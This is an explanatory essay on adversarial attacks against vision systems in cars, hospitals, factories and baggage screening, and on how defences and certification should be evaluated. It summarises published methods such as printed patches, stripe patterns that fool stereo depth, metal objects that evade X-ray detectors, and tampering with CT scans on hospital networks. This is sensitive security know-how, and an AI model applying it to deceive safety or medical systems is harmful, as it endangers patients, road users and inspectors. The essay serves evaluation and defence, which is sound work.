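AUROC covers every threshold, including those that no operator would accept. One of the attacks on Faster R-CNN makes objects vanish, much as an attacker might want to erase a tumour. HadamardNet's regression score had an AUROC of 70.6% against this attack on PASCAL VOC. At a threshold with false alarms on 5% of clean images, it caught only 1.7% of the attacked images, fewer than the roughly 5% that random alarms at the same rate would have caught.

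A false-alarm rate of 5% also means very different things in different settings. A car's camera that takes 30 images a second would set off

30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms a second,

or 5,400 an hour. No car could brake or hand over to the driver that often. A hospital that processes 200 scans a day would get

200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day,

which staff could check by hand, especially if a radiologist looks at every scan anyway. A factory that photographs 10,000 parts a day would get 500.

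Even ten alarms a day may be too many if attacks are rare. Suppose one scan in 10,000 is attacked and the detector catches 80% of attacks. In the 50 days the hospital takes to process 10,000 scans, it would get about 500 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones. About one alarm in 600 would be real, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

A car can reduce the number of false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so whatever confuses the detector in one is likely to confuse it in the next. If the errors were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about once every four and a half minutes at 30 images a second.

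To keep false alarms to one an hour without this kind of filtering, the detector could wrongly flag only one clean image in 108,000. The public Cityscapes validation set has 500 images, so one false alarm there is a rate of 0.2%, more than 200 times too high. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on those images could still raise too many to be usable in a car.

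## Who can alter the image in each setting

Most of the attacks described so far changed pixel values in a stored image. They do harm only if someone can change those values in a working system, or change the scene so that the camera records something similar. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that most papers on defences did not relate to any specific security concern. They asked researchers to spell out what the attacker wants and is able to change. They also warned that if an attacker can reach the same goal more easily without fooling the model, tests of adversarial examples may miss something important about the system's security.

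### From the scene to the decision

In a car, the camera sends each image to the car's computer, which runs the segmenter on it almost at once. Other software then uses the labels to plan steering and braking. An attacker would have to run code on that computer to add a perturbation of 8/255 to the image, and could then probably send false labels or braking commands instead. The more realistic threat is a pattern placed in front of the camera, since anyone can get to the street.

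More people and machines handle a hospital scan, as *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes. A technician runs the CT scanner from a workstation, which sends the scan over the network to a central server called the *PACS* (picture archiving and communication system). A radiologist then opens it on another computer, and other departments can often load it too. An attacker could change the scan on any of these machines or on the cables between them.

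In a typical factory, each part stops or passes under a fixed lamp and camera. A nearby computer calculates the anomaly score from the image, which does not have to leave the building, and a machine removes the part if the score is too high.

| Where the change happens | Car | Hospital | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Anyone near the road | Patient, technician | Supplier, production worker |
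| Lens or sensor | Someone with access to the car | Clinical staff, service technician | Maintenance staff |
| Stored or transmitted image | Someone who controls the car's computer | Staff with access, intruder on the network | Staff with access, intruder on the network |
| Final decision | Someone who controls the car's computer | Doctor, billing staff, insurer | Operator who sets the threshold |

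### Printed patches on the road

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches on driving segmenters by pasting them into stored images, then placing them on billboards in a driving simulator, and finally printing them on a poster.

They made some patches for a single fixed position in the image. They made others with *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which looks for the patch δ that maximises the average loss over random changes t to its size, position and brightness values:

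max over δ of E_t[L(f(x with t(δ) pasted in), y)].

The idea resembles dynamic scaling, which makes whole-image perturbations work at several sizes. In the CARLA simulator, they also made *scene-specific* patches, using the known positions of the camera and the billboard to calculate exactly how the patch would appear in each training image.

The table shows how much further each patch lowered mIoU than a random pattern did, averaged over the real-time segmenters ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet. The patches were 150 by 300 pixels, and the simulated billboards were 3.75 by 7.5 metres.

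| Patch | Pasted into Cityscapes images | On billboards in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Made for a fixed position | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| Made with EOT | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Scene-specific | – | 0.06 |

The patches that did the most damage in stored images did almost none on a billboard. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because Nesti and colleagues retrained the segmenters for the simulator and a billboard takes up a different share of each image. The ranking within each column is more reliable, and it reverses from one column to the other. Strong results for patches that always sit at the same place and size, as in the transfer tests by Shekhar and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence about roadside posters.

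Even the scene-specific patches lowered mIoU by 0.13 in only two of the nine combinations of segmenter and billboard, and by 0.06 or less in the other seven.

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 images with a dashboard camera, used them to make an EOT patch against ICNet, and printed it as a one-by-two-metre poster. The poster changed the labels over a significant area around it, which a random poster did not, but distant parts of the scene kept their labels. The effect also weakened as the poster moved away from the camera. Nesti and colleagues question the practical relevance of such attacks on driving segmenters, but this test was small. It covered one network, and its results are shown as label maps without an mIoU. They could not yet try the scene-specific method outdoors.

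Printed patches have worked much better against object detectors. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a person stood in the road with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest while a car approached. The detector was more than 90% confident that it saw a person when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when the patch was printed on it. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports high success rates for printed patches in real scenes.

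The patch's position may explain part of the difference. The sheet of paper on the pedestrian's chest only had to hide the person wearing it, whereas the billboards had to cause wrong labels elsewhere in the street. Nesti and colleagues excluded the patch's own pixels from the loss. A patch worn by a pedestrian might need only a local effect, so the weak results for billboards don't show that a segmenter would still recognise that pedestrian.

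Viewing angle and distance also limit how well physical patches work against other kinds of model. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real scenes as three-dimensional models, attached a fixed patch to an object and rendered it from many positions. They attacked classifiers and object detectors in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches that worked from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances.

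They also photographed printed patches in seven real scenes. The success rates in their renderings agreed with those in the photographs to 99.3%, compared with 93.5% for the usual method of warping a flat patch and pasting it into an image. For close views from the side, the usual method could predict a high success rate for patches that almost never worked in reality.

### A pattern that changes distance

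In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that physical patterns still work against current sensors. Their target was the stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from the small shift between the two images. With focal length f in pixels, lenses B metres apart and a shift of d pixels, the distance is

Z = fB/d.

Suppose f is 700 and B is 0.12. The back of a car 10 metres away then shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If the back of the car has evenly spaced stripes, the software may match a stripe in one image with the neighbouring stripe in the other. An error of 4 pixels would put the car at 6.8 or 19 metres, depending on the direction of the error.

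The attack needs only a simple repeating pattern and no gradients. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, it made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Three neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness, as did a system that combines stereo images with laser measurements. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework.

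According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and tested their approach with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. Ordinary fences with regular stripes can cause the same error without an attacker.

The study attacks depth estimation rather than segmentation. The car could brake for no reason even if a segmenter labeled every pixel of the striped vehicle correctly. The study is good evidence that someone with access only to the scene can affect a car, but not that the printed patches are any more effective against segmenters.

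### Fraud and easier options in medicine

Medical attackers often have a clearer motive than someone who puts up a misleading billboard. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point to how US healthcare pays for treatment. Doctors and hospitals report codes for each patient's illnesses and procedures, and some choose whichever codes pay the most. The paper cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers already demand particular tests before they pay some claims, and may come to demand that an algorithm confirm the diagnosis. Anyone able to manipulate the algorithm's output could then influence whether the insurer pays.

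They give several hypothetical examples. A dermatologist who wants to bill for unnecessary surgery could perturb photographs of harmless moles so that the insurer's model confirms the need for it. A company testing a cancer drug could perturb chest scans so that a model reports a better response. This example is the closest to segmentation because the measured size of a tumour depends on its outline. An insurer could perturb images to hide mild eye disease and avoid paying for operations.

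All of them already handle the images, so none has to break into a computer network. They may not have the model's weights, but perturbations and patches made on separately trained models with the same architecture also worked well against the three classifiers in the study.

Someone with this access may have simpler ways to cheat. The dermatologist could write a false diagnosis, bill for an operation that never happened, or send in a photograph of someone else's melanoma. If the insurer bases its final decision on the model's output, a false diagnosis alone won't be enough, but a swapped photograph might be.

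Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for copies submitted under other names. An adversarially perturbed image passes both checks because it keeps the patient's identifying features. If the mole is a borderline case, an expert reviewing the photograph will also find it hard to say that the model was fooled.

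This reply works against swapped images but less well against edited ones. Mirsky and colleagues trained neural networks to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it by redrawing a small cube of the scan. They gave three radiologists a mix of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and declared 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. Even when they knew about the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with an added tumour and 87% of those with a removed one. A leading lung cancer screening model misclassified every altered scan.

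Such an edit would probably pass an identity check, because the rest of the scan still shows the patient's own anatomy. It is also more useful than an adversarial perturbation to an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis, because it fools the radiologist as well as the model.

Perturbing a scan makes more sense for a fraudster than drawing in a tumour when a model decides alone and people may inspect the image later. A biopsy or another scan could expose the fake tumour. A perturbed scan still shows the true anatomy, so the fraudster can blame the model for the error.

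The fraudster might not have to stay within the usual perturbation budget either. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between imperceptible changes and those that merely don't look suspicious. An insurer's reviewer has no original to compare with the submitted photograph, so a visible change in colour or sharpness could go unnoticed. Tests limited to 8/255 may therefore underestimate what this attacker can do.

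Outsiders may also be able to reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network. They could control the device from a waiting room about 20 metres away, and it intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's systems had sent without effective encryption.

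Neither paper documents a real attack on a patient's scan. The fraud cases are hypothetical, and the intrusion was a permitted test.

As a defence, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a *hash* of each image as soon as they capture it. A hash is a short code calculated from the image. It almost certainly changes if any pixel does, so it would reveal later tampering. It wouldn't reveal a patch that an eye doctor had stuck to the lens of a retinal camera, because the original image would already contain the patch. This lens attack is another of their hypothetical cases. They tested patches only by adding them to stored images.

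### Factory cameras and baggage scanners

Several of the obstacles to using patches on the road are absent in a factory. The view of each part barely changes, so a patch that works only in a narrow range of angles and distances could work on every part. Finlayson and colleagues make the same point about medical images, which staff take from standard positions.

Restricted premises keep passers-by away from the camera, but a supplier can still alter parts before delivery. A supplier with a bad batch has an obvious motive to get it past the customer's inspection. Workers and maintenance contractors can also reach the parts, and some can reach the camera or the computer.

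A visible patch is a poor way to hide a defect from an industrial anomaly detector, which is likely to flag the patch as a defect too. False alarms are easier to cause, and a smear of paint might be enough, without any computation. To hide a scratch, a mark would have to lower the anomaly score of the damaged area and also look normal, so a dishonest supplier might find it easier to fill and polish the scratch.

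Baggage screening is the nearest case with physical tests. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) made metal objects that stop X-ray detectors from correctly identifying knives and scissors in luggage. As in a factory, the imaging machine is fixed and an outsider supplies the object.

Printed patches don't work on X-rays. If a beam of intensity I₀ passes through material of thickness x, the intensity that comes out is

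I = I₀ e^(−μx),

where μ depends on the material. A layer of ink is so thin that μx is close to zero and I barely changes. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the shape of small metal objects instead. They scanned samples of iron, aluminium and plastic of different thicknesses and fitted a formula that converts thickness into X-ray colour. With this formula they could follow a detector's gradient back to the shape of the object. A separate search chose positions near the prohibited item but not on top of it.

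They printed 16 objects in iron, packed them with everyday items and produced 80 images on a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports. The table shows the detectors' mean average precision (*mAP*), which is higher when a detector finds more items and gives fewer false alarms, up to a perfect score of 100.

| Adversarial objects | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 95.4 |
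| Added to stored images | 30.3 | 27.2 |
| Printed, best positions | 33.2 | 24.7 |
| Printed, slightly moved and rotated | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Printed, random positions | 76.2 | 75.6 |

Unlike the road patches, the printed objects worked almost as well as their digital versions when they stayed in the best positions, and did slightly more damage against Faster R-CNN. Moving them reduced the effect far more than printing them did. Luggage shifts on its way to the scanner, but a supplier's mark would stay in place on the part, so results in a factory might be closer to the "best positions" row than to the random one.

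The scores overstate how easily a knife would get through. The attack was designed to produce any wrong label, and an inspector would still open a bag if the detector called a folding knife a utility knife. In a digital test, Liu and colleagues also tried to make the items disappear from the detector's output. This lowered DOAM's mAP to 38.8, a smaller drop than the original attack's 23.1, but increased missed detections from 1,274 to 1,632. They had to use their own detectors because the scanner's commercial detection software was secret, and they note that human inspectors would still make smuggling difficult.

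Baggage detectors look for a fixed list of items and ignore most other things in a suitcase, including odd pieces of iron. An industrial anomaly detector would probably flag the iron. The attack would be better suited to a factory model trained to find listed defects, such as cracks in X-rayed castings, because that model is not trained to reject a part for an unfamiliar shape beside the crack.

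## What evidence would support a claim of general robustness

Papers on segmentation attacks often give medicine as a reason for the work but test only on other images. Song and colleagues mention medical image analysis in the first sentence of their introduction to SegTrans, but they tested on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. Matyasko and colleagues motivate TsallisPGD with self-driving cars and medical imaging, and tested on Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. Neither group claims to have attacked a medical model, but someone who reads only the introductions could easily think they had.

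Press coverage can generalize a result further. NC State's *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want* announced that RisingAttacK worked against all of the most widely used computer vision systems, and gave the example of a hacker who installs code on an X-ray machine to cause wrong diagnoses. PCtipp's *Computer-Vision-Systeme sind manipulierbar* repeated the example for Swiss readers. A caption in NC State's *Rising to a New Challenge* (2025) adds that medical imaging systems, autonomous vehicles and many robots use the four models under attack.

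The experiments behind these articles were much narrower. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) attacked four classifiers that use public ImageNet weights, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, that all four models classified correctly. They did not test X-rays, street scenes or segmentation models.

RisingAttacK is a white-box attack that controls which classes a model ranks highest and in what order. For example, it can make a classifier rank car first, tree second and table third for a photograph of a dog. At each step it uses the network's gradients to approximate the network, finds the few directions in the image that affect the ranking most, and looks for the smallest combination of them that gives the chosen order. Paniagua and colleagues tested it by choosing the order of up to 30 of ImageNet's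 1,000 classes and requiring only that the rest rank lower. The table shows the success rate after 60 steps and, for the successful attacks, the average size of the largest change to any colour value.

| Model | One chosen class | Largest change | 30 chosen classes in order | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 1.6/255 | 66.4% | 13/255 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 2.2/255 | 40.7% | 27/255 |
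| ViT-B | 93.9% | 1.5/255 | 95.3% | 22/255 |
| DeiT-B | 97.9% | 1.3/255 | 51.5% | 21/255 |

When RisingAttacK targets 30 chosen classes, its changes to the image are well above 8/255, which Paniagua and colleagues treat as the limit for an invisible perturbation. A model that chooses between two diagnoses has no such list of classes to reorder, so only the attack with one chosen class applies, and older methods already do that well. Ma and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50 X-ray classifier to zero accuracy using ordinary PGD at 1/255. RisingAttacK would therefore probably fool that classifier too, but the paper doesn't test whether the method transfers. The attacker would also need the classifier's weights, which may not be on the X-ray machine.

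### A grid for each kind of transfer

A claim that a defence works in general needs far more evidence than a claim that an attack sometimes carries over. One successful attack is enough to show that a new model is vulnerable, but a model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to a different one.

Researchers could arrange the tests in a grid, with a row for each field in which they developed the attack or detector and a column for each field in which they try it. They would need three such grids, one for each thing they transfer between fields.

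| Grid | What moves from row to column | What the testers may change |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The attack procedure | The loss and settings, chosen on separate images |
| Perturbation | The finished perturbation | Only its size and colour format, by a rule fixed in advance |
| Detector | The trained detector and its threshold | Nothing at first, then the threshold, then the training data, with a result for each |

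The cells on the diagonal, such as driving to driving, are the baseline. If a perturbation fails on a second driving segmenter, its failure on a CT scan may not be due to the change of field. Each direction between two fields also needs its own cell, since testing an attack made on a chest X-ray model against photographs doesn't show whether attacks transfer in the other direction. None of the experiments above fills the perturbation cell from driving segmenters to medical scans.

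Some of the conditions for a fair test depend on the column.

| | Driving segmenter | Medical segmenter | Industrial anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical meaning of the budget | Brightness levels, or the size of a poster | Hounsfield units for CT | Brightness levels, compared with the faintest defect |
| Metric | IoU for pedestrians and other small classes | Dice for the tumour alone, and the share of tumours missed | Missed defects and false alarms |
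| Threshold, fixed before the attack | Tolerable false alarms per hour | Tolerable false alarms per day | The score above which the factory rejects a part |
| Adaptive attack | Removes a pedestrian without raising the alarm | Erases a tumour while keeping features in their normal range | Lowers the score of the damaged patches only |

Every cell also needs a random-noise control with the same largest and average change as the attack. Suppose a segmenter scores 80 Dice points on clean scans, 76 with noise and 74 with a perturbation from a street model. The perturbation lowers the score by six points, only two more than noise does.

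The evidence must cover several architectures because the ranking of networks can change with the attack, as it did on abdominal CT. Testing only one network would not show whether a result was due to the field or to the network.

Thresholds matter most when testing detectors. Görnhardt and colleagues used a single threshold for all attacks, which is closer to real use than choosing the best threshold for each. The test must also use an attacker who knows about the detector. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) warn in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* that detection is not a hard defence, because an attacker can construct an image that misleads several tasks or models at once.

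Testing four architectures, five budgets and ten attacks would take 200 runs per cell, or 1,800 for a grid of nine cells. That is a lot of work but feasible, since Halmosi and colleagues ran all 280 combinations of their models, datasets and attacks.

### Why one attack is not enough

Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 60 of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 100. Tested against either attack alone, the model appears robust on 40% of the images, but an attacker who tries both fools it on all of them. An *attack ensemble* therefore runs several attacks on each image and keeps the most harmful result.

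In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) built SEA, an ensemble of three attacks that Nafez and colleagues later ran against PatchGuard. The attacks differ in how they treat pixels that are already misclassified. One replaces the cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. The gradient of this divergence fades to zero as a pixel becomes badly wrong. Another, MaskedPGD, leaves misclassified pixels out of the cross-entropy.

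The last attack targets mIoU. Researchers usually calculate mIoU over the whole test set, so an attacker who sees one image at a time can't lower it directly. For each class, however,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN),

and the right-hand side is simply the share of the class's pixels that the model labels correctly. The attacker can lower this share image by image by dividing each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class. If tumours filled 0.2% of a set of scans, a tumour pixel would then count 499 times as much as a background pixel.

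Croce and colleagues compared the attacks on a hardened segmenter for PASCAL VOC, whose encoder started from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. On clean images, the segmenter labels 92.7% of pixels correctly and scores 75.9% mIoU. Each entry below gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU under attack.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
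| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Masked, balanced by class | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

At 12/255, the model labels 45.3% of pixels correctly under SegPGD but only 28.1% under SEA, so testing with SegPGD alone would overstate its robustness. At 4/255, the choice of attack makes little difference. The strongest single attack also depends on the perturbation budget and the metric. At 8/255, the Jensen–Shannon attack lowers accuracy the most, while the balanced attack lowers mIoU the most.

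According to Matyasko and colleagues, weak early attacks on segmentation models led researchers to believe mistakenly that these models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 hardened models with ten attacks, including four from a version of SEA. No attack was the strongest in every case. The table shows their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes at 8/255, counting only the most harmful attack on each image.

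| Training | Pixel accuracy, clean → attacked | mIoU, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 |
| Hardened with SegPGD, half of the images attacked | 91.8 → 0.0 | 59.7 → 0.0 |
| Hardened with SegPGD, all images attacked | 83.3 → 69.8 | 31.2 → 20.3 |

Training with half the images attacked gave no protection against the full set of attacks. The model trained only on attacked images seems fairly robust by pixel accuracy, but its mIoU is low even without an attack.

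The usual metrics also don't show which objects an attack removes. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are often easier to attack than large ones, and that the models from Croce and colleagues seem to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. Halmosi's group recommends also averaging the mIoU of individual images, which gives small objects more weight. A bias against small objects would matter even more in medicine, where a tumour is often the smallest object in the scan.

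An average can also hide a failed attack. PatchGuard's score on capsules, for example, rose under attack. Using an ensemble of attacks makes such failures less likely, but all the attacks in it can fail for the same reason.

### From one budget to a curve

Most tests also fix a single perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues instead look for the smallest perturbation that fools a model on each image. They use these sizes to plot the share of images the model still gets right as the budget grows. In the invented example below, the sizes are in brightness levels.

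| | Smallest successful perturbation on four images | Right at budget 4 | Right at budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3, 9, 9 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 0% |

Model B looks perfect at a perturbation budget of 4 and useless at 6, so the ranking depends on which budget the testers happened to choose.

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 hardened classifiers, 20 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. When they varied the per-pixel budget, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. Only one pair swapped places above the usual per-pixel budget, so most of this reordering presumably happens at smaller budgets. When they measured perturbations by length, as in AdvRAD's guarantee, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

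They built their ensembles from a pool of attacks by repeatedly giving more computing time to whichever attack improved the result most for the time added. They chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. On 10 of those 13, the ensemble for per-pixel budgets, when allowed the most computing time, came at least as close as AutoAttack to the worst result from the whole pool. But the gains were all under one percentage point, so for the per-pixel budgets common in segmentation, the full curve is a bigger improvement than the stronger attack.

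Such curves would suit comparisons between fields because a reader can look up any perturbation budget and convert it into physical units. Testers would first have to define a successful attack for each field. ALMAProx, one of the attacks Halmosi and colleagues used, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify 99% of pixels. For a scan, it would be more useful to find the smallest change in Hounsfield units that erases the tumour from the segmentation, and for a manufactured part, the smallest change that moves its score across the threshold.

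### What certification guarantees

Even the best ensemble of attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness, since an untried attack may do more damage. A *certificate* gives a lower limit by proving, for one model and one image, that no perturbation up to a given size can change the output. According to *RRISE* (2026), such guarantees hold regardless of how the attacker made the perturbation, whereas defences backed only by tests remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

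The main method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted it to segmentation as follows:

1. They make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. They run the segmenter on a first batch of copies and note each pixel's most common label.
3. They count how often that label appears in a second, separate batch.
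4. They keep the label if a statistical test shows that its probability under noise is above a threshold τ. Otherwise the model *abstains* and gives the pixel no label.

The labels that remain can't change under any perturbation of length up to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.67 and R is about 0.17, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

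A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so if each pixel's statistical test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly keeping a label, some 2,000 pixels could be wrong. The simplest correction divides 0.1% by the number of pixels, which limits the chance of even one error in the image to 0.1%. With τ = 0.75, a pixel whose label never changes then needs 75 noisy copies instead of 25. A pixel whose label appears 80% of the time needs well over 2,000 to have an even chance of passing. Allowing the model to abstain on such pixels keeps them from invalidating the result for the whole image.

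Fischer and colleagues certified up to 88% of pixels as correct on Cityscapes, with an mIoU of 0.6, and up to 55% on the more varied Pascal Context, with an mIoU of 0.2. They too mention medical imaging as a motivation but didn't test their method on medical images.

One limitation of these guarantees is that the certified perturbations are far smaller than those in most attack papers. If an attack changes all 6.3 million colour values of a full Cityscapes image equally, a length of 0.17 allows each to change by about a sixtieth of one brightness level. The same length would allow a change of eight brightness levels (8/255) to only 28 of those values. An adversarial patch is far outside the guarantee, because changing a single colour value from zero to full brightness already has a length of 1.

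The certificate proves that a label stays the same, even if the label is wrong. If the model labels a pedestrian as road in most of the noisy copies, the attacker can't change that label. Only a comparison with the true labels, as in the 88% figure, shows how many of the certified pixels are right.

The model tends to abstain where classes meet. On a street this mostly affects the outlines of cars and buildings, but in a small tumour the boundary region may make up much of the area. If the 524-pixel tumour in the earlier example were round, its radius would be about 13 pixels. A model that abstained on the outer three-pixel ring would leave 41% of the tumour unlabelled.

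The noise can also hide details a medical model needs. In a CT window of 400 Hounsfield units, σ = 0.25 corresponds to 100 units of noise, while the liver tumour in the earlier example differed from its surroundings by only 20. A network can find a large tumour in such noise by averaging over many voxels, but it could miss a small one. Less noise would preserve more detail but shrink the radius in proportion.

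Certification is also slow. *RRISE* cites earlier work on classifiers that used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and more than 1,500 hours of graphics-card time for 50,000 images. That is nearly two minutes per image, which could be acceptable in a hospital but is too slow for a car. *RRISE* proposes training a second network to predict the result of the sampling.

Exact verification avoids random sampling but is hard to scale. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes earlier formal methods that certify individual pixels in simple images, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST.

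A certificate from randomized smoothing holds only for a particular image and a particular smoothed model, so a certificate for a street scene is no evidence of robustness on a CT scan. Researchers can rerun smoothing on scans to get new certificates.

### How much a few tests can show

Suppose an attack fails on all 300 images in a test. If its true success rate is p and the images are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

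p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds on at most about 1% of such images. The limit applies only to that attack, model and budget, and to images from the same source.

Images are often not independent. If the 300 images are slices from ten patients, and the attack either works on all of a patient's slices or on none, the test contains only ten independent results and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Successive frames from one drive have the same problem. Industrial inspection test sets are also small. The bottle category of MVTec AD has 63 defective test images, so a detector that misses none of them under attack could still miss up to 4.6% of defective bottles.

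The same formula applies to fields. Suppose a defence holds up in driving, medical imaging and industrial inspection. Even if these three were a random sample of all the fields where people might use it, the share of fields in which it fails could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

If a defence succeeds in all three fields tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of fields where it fails is still 63%. Testing more images in each field makes the three results more certain but doesn't lower that limit. To bring it below 10%, the defence would have to succeed in all of 29 randomly chosen fields. These calculations assume random choice, but researchers tend to work in fields with public data, so even the 63% limit is too optimistic.

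Claims that an attack works everywhere have the same weakness. If it succeeds in all three fields, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it works in at least 37% of fields, again assuming a random sample. An explanation of how the attack works can support a broader claim. For example, PGD needs only a usable gradient, so it will probably run on many models in untested fields.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

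The EU AI Act's robustness requirement is narrower than general robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a list of attacks or a pass mark.

Of the three settings, Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies most directly to medicine. A medical segmenter counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that EU device law requires an independent body to assess. Cars come under separate vehicle approval law, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when writing new rules under that law. A factory model that only sorts good parts from bad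 ones is normally not high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will then have to show that a device is robust for its own intended purpose, and tests on Cityscapes can't show that.
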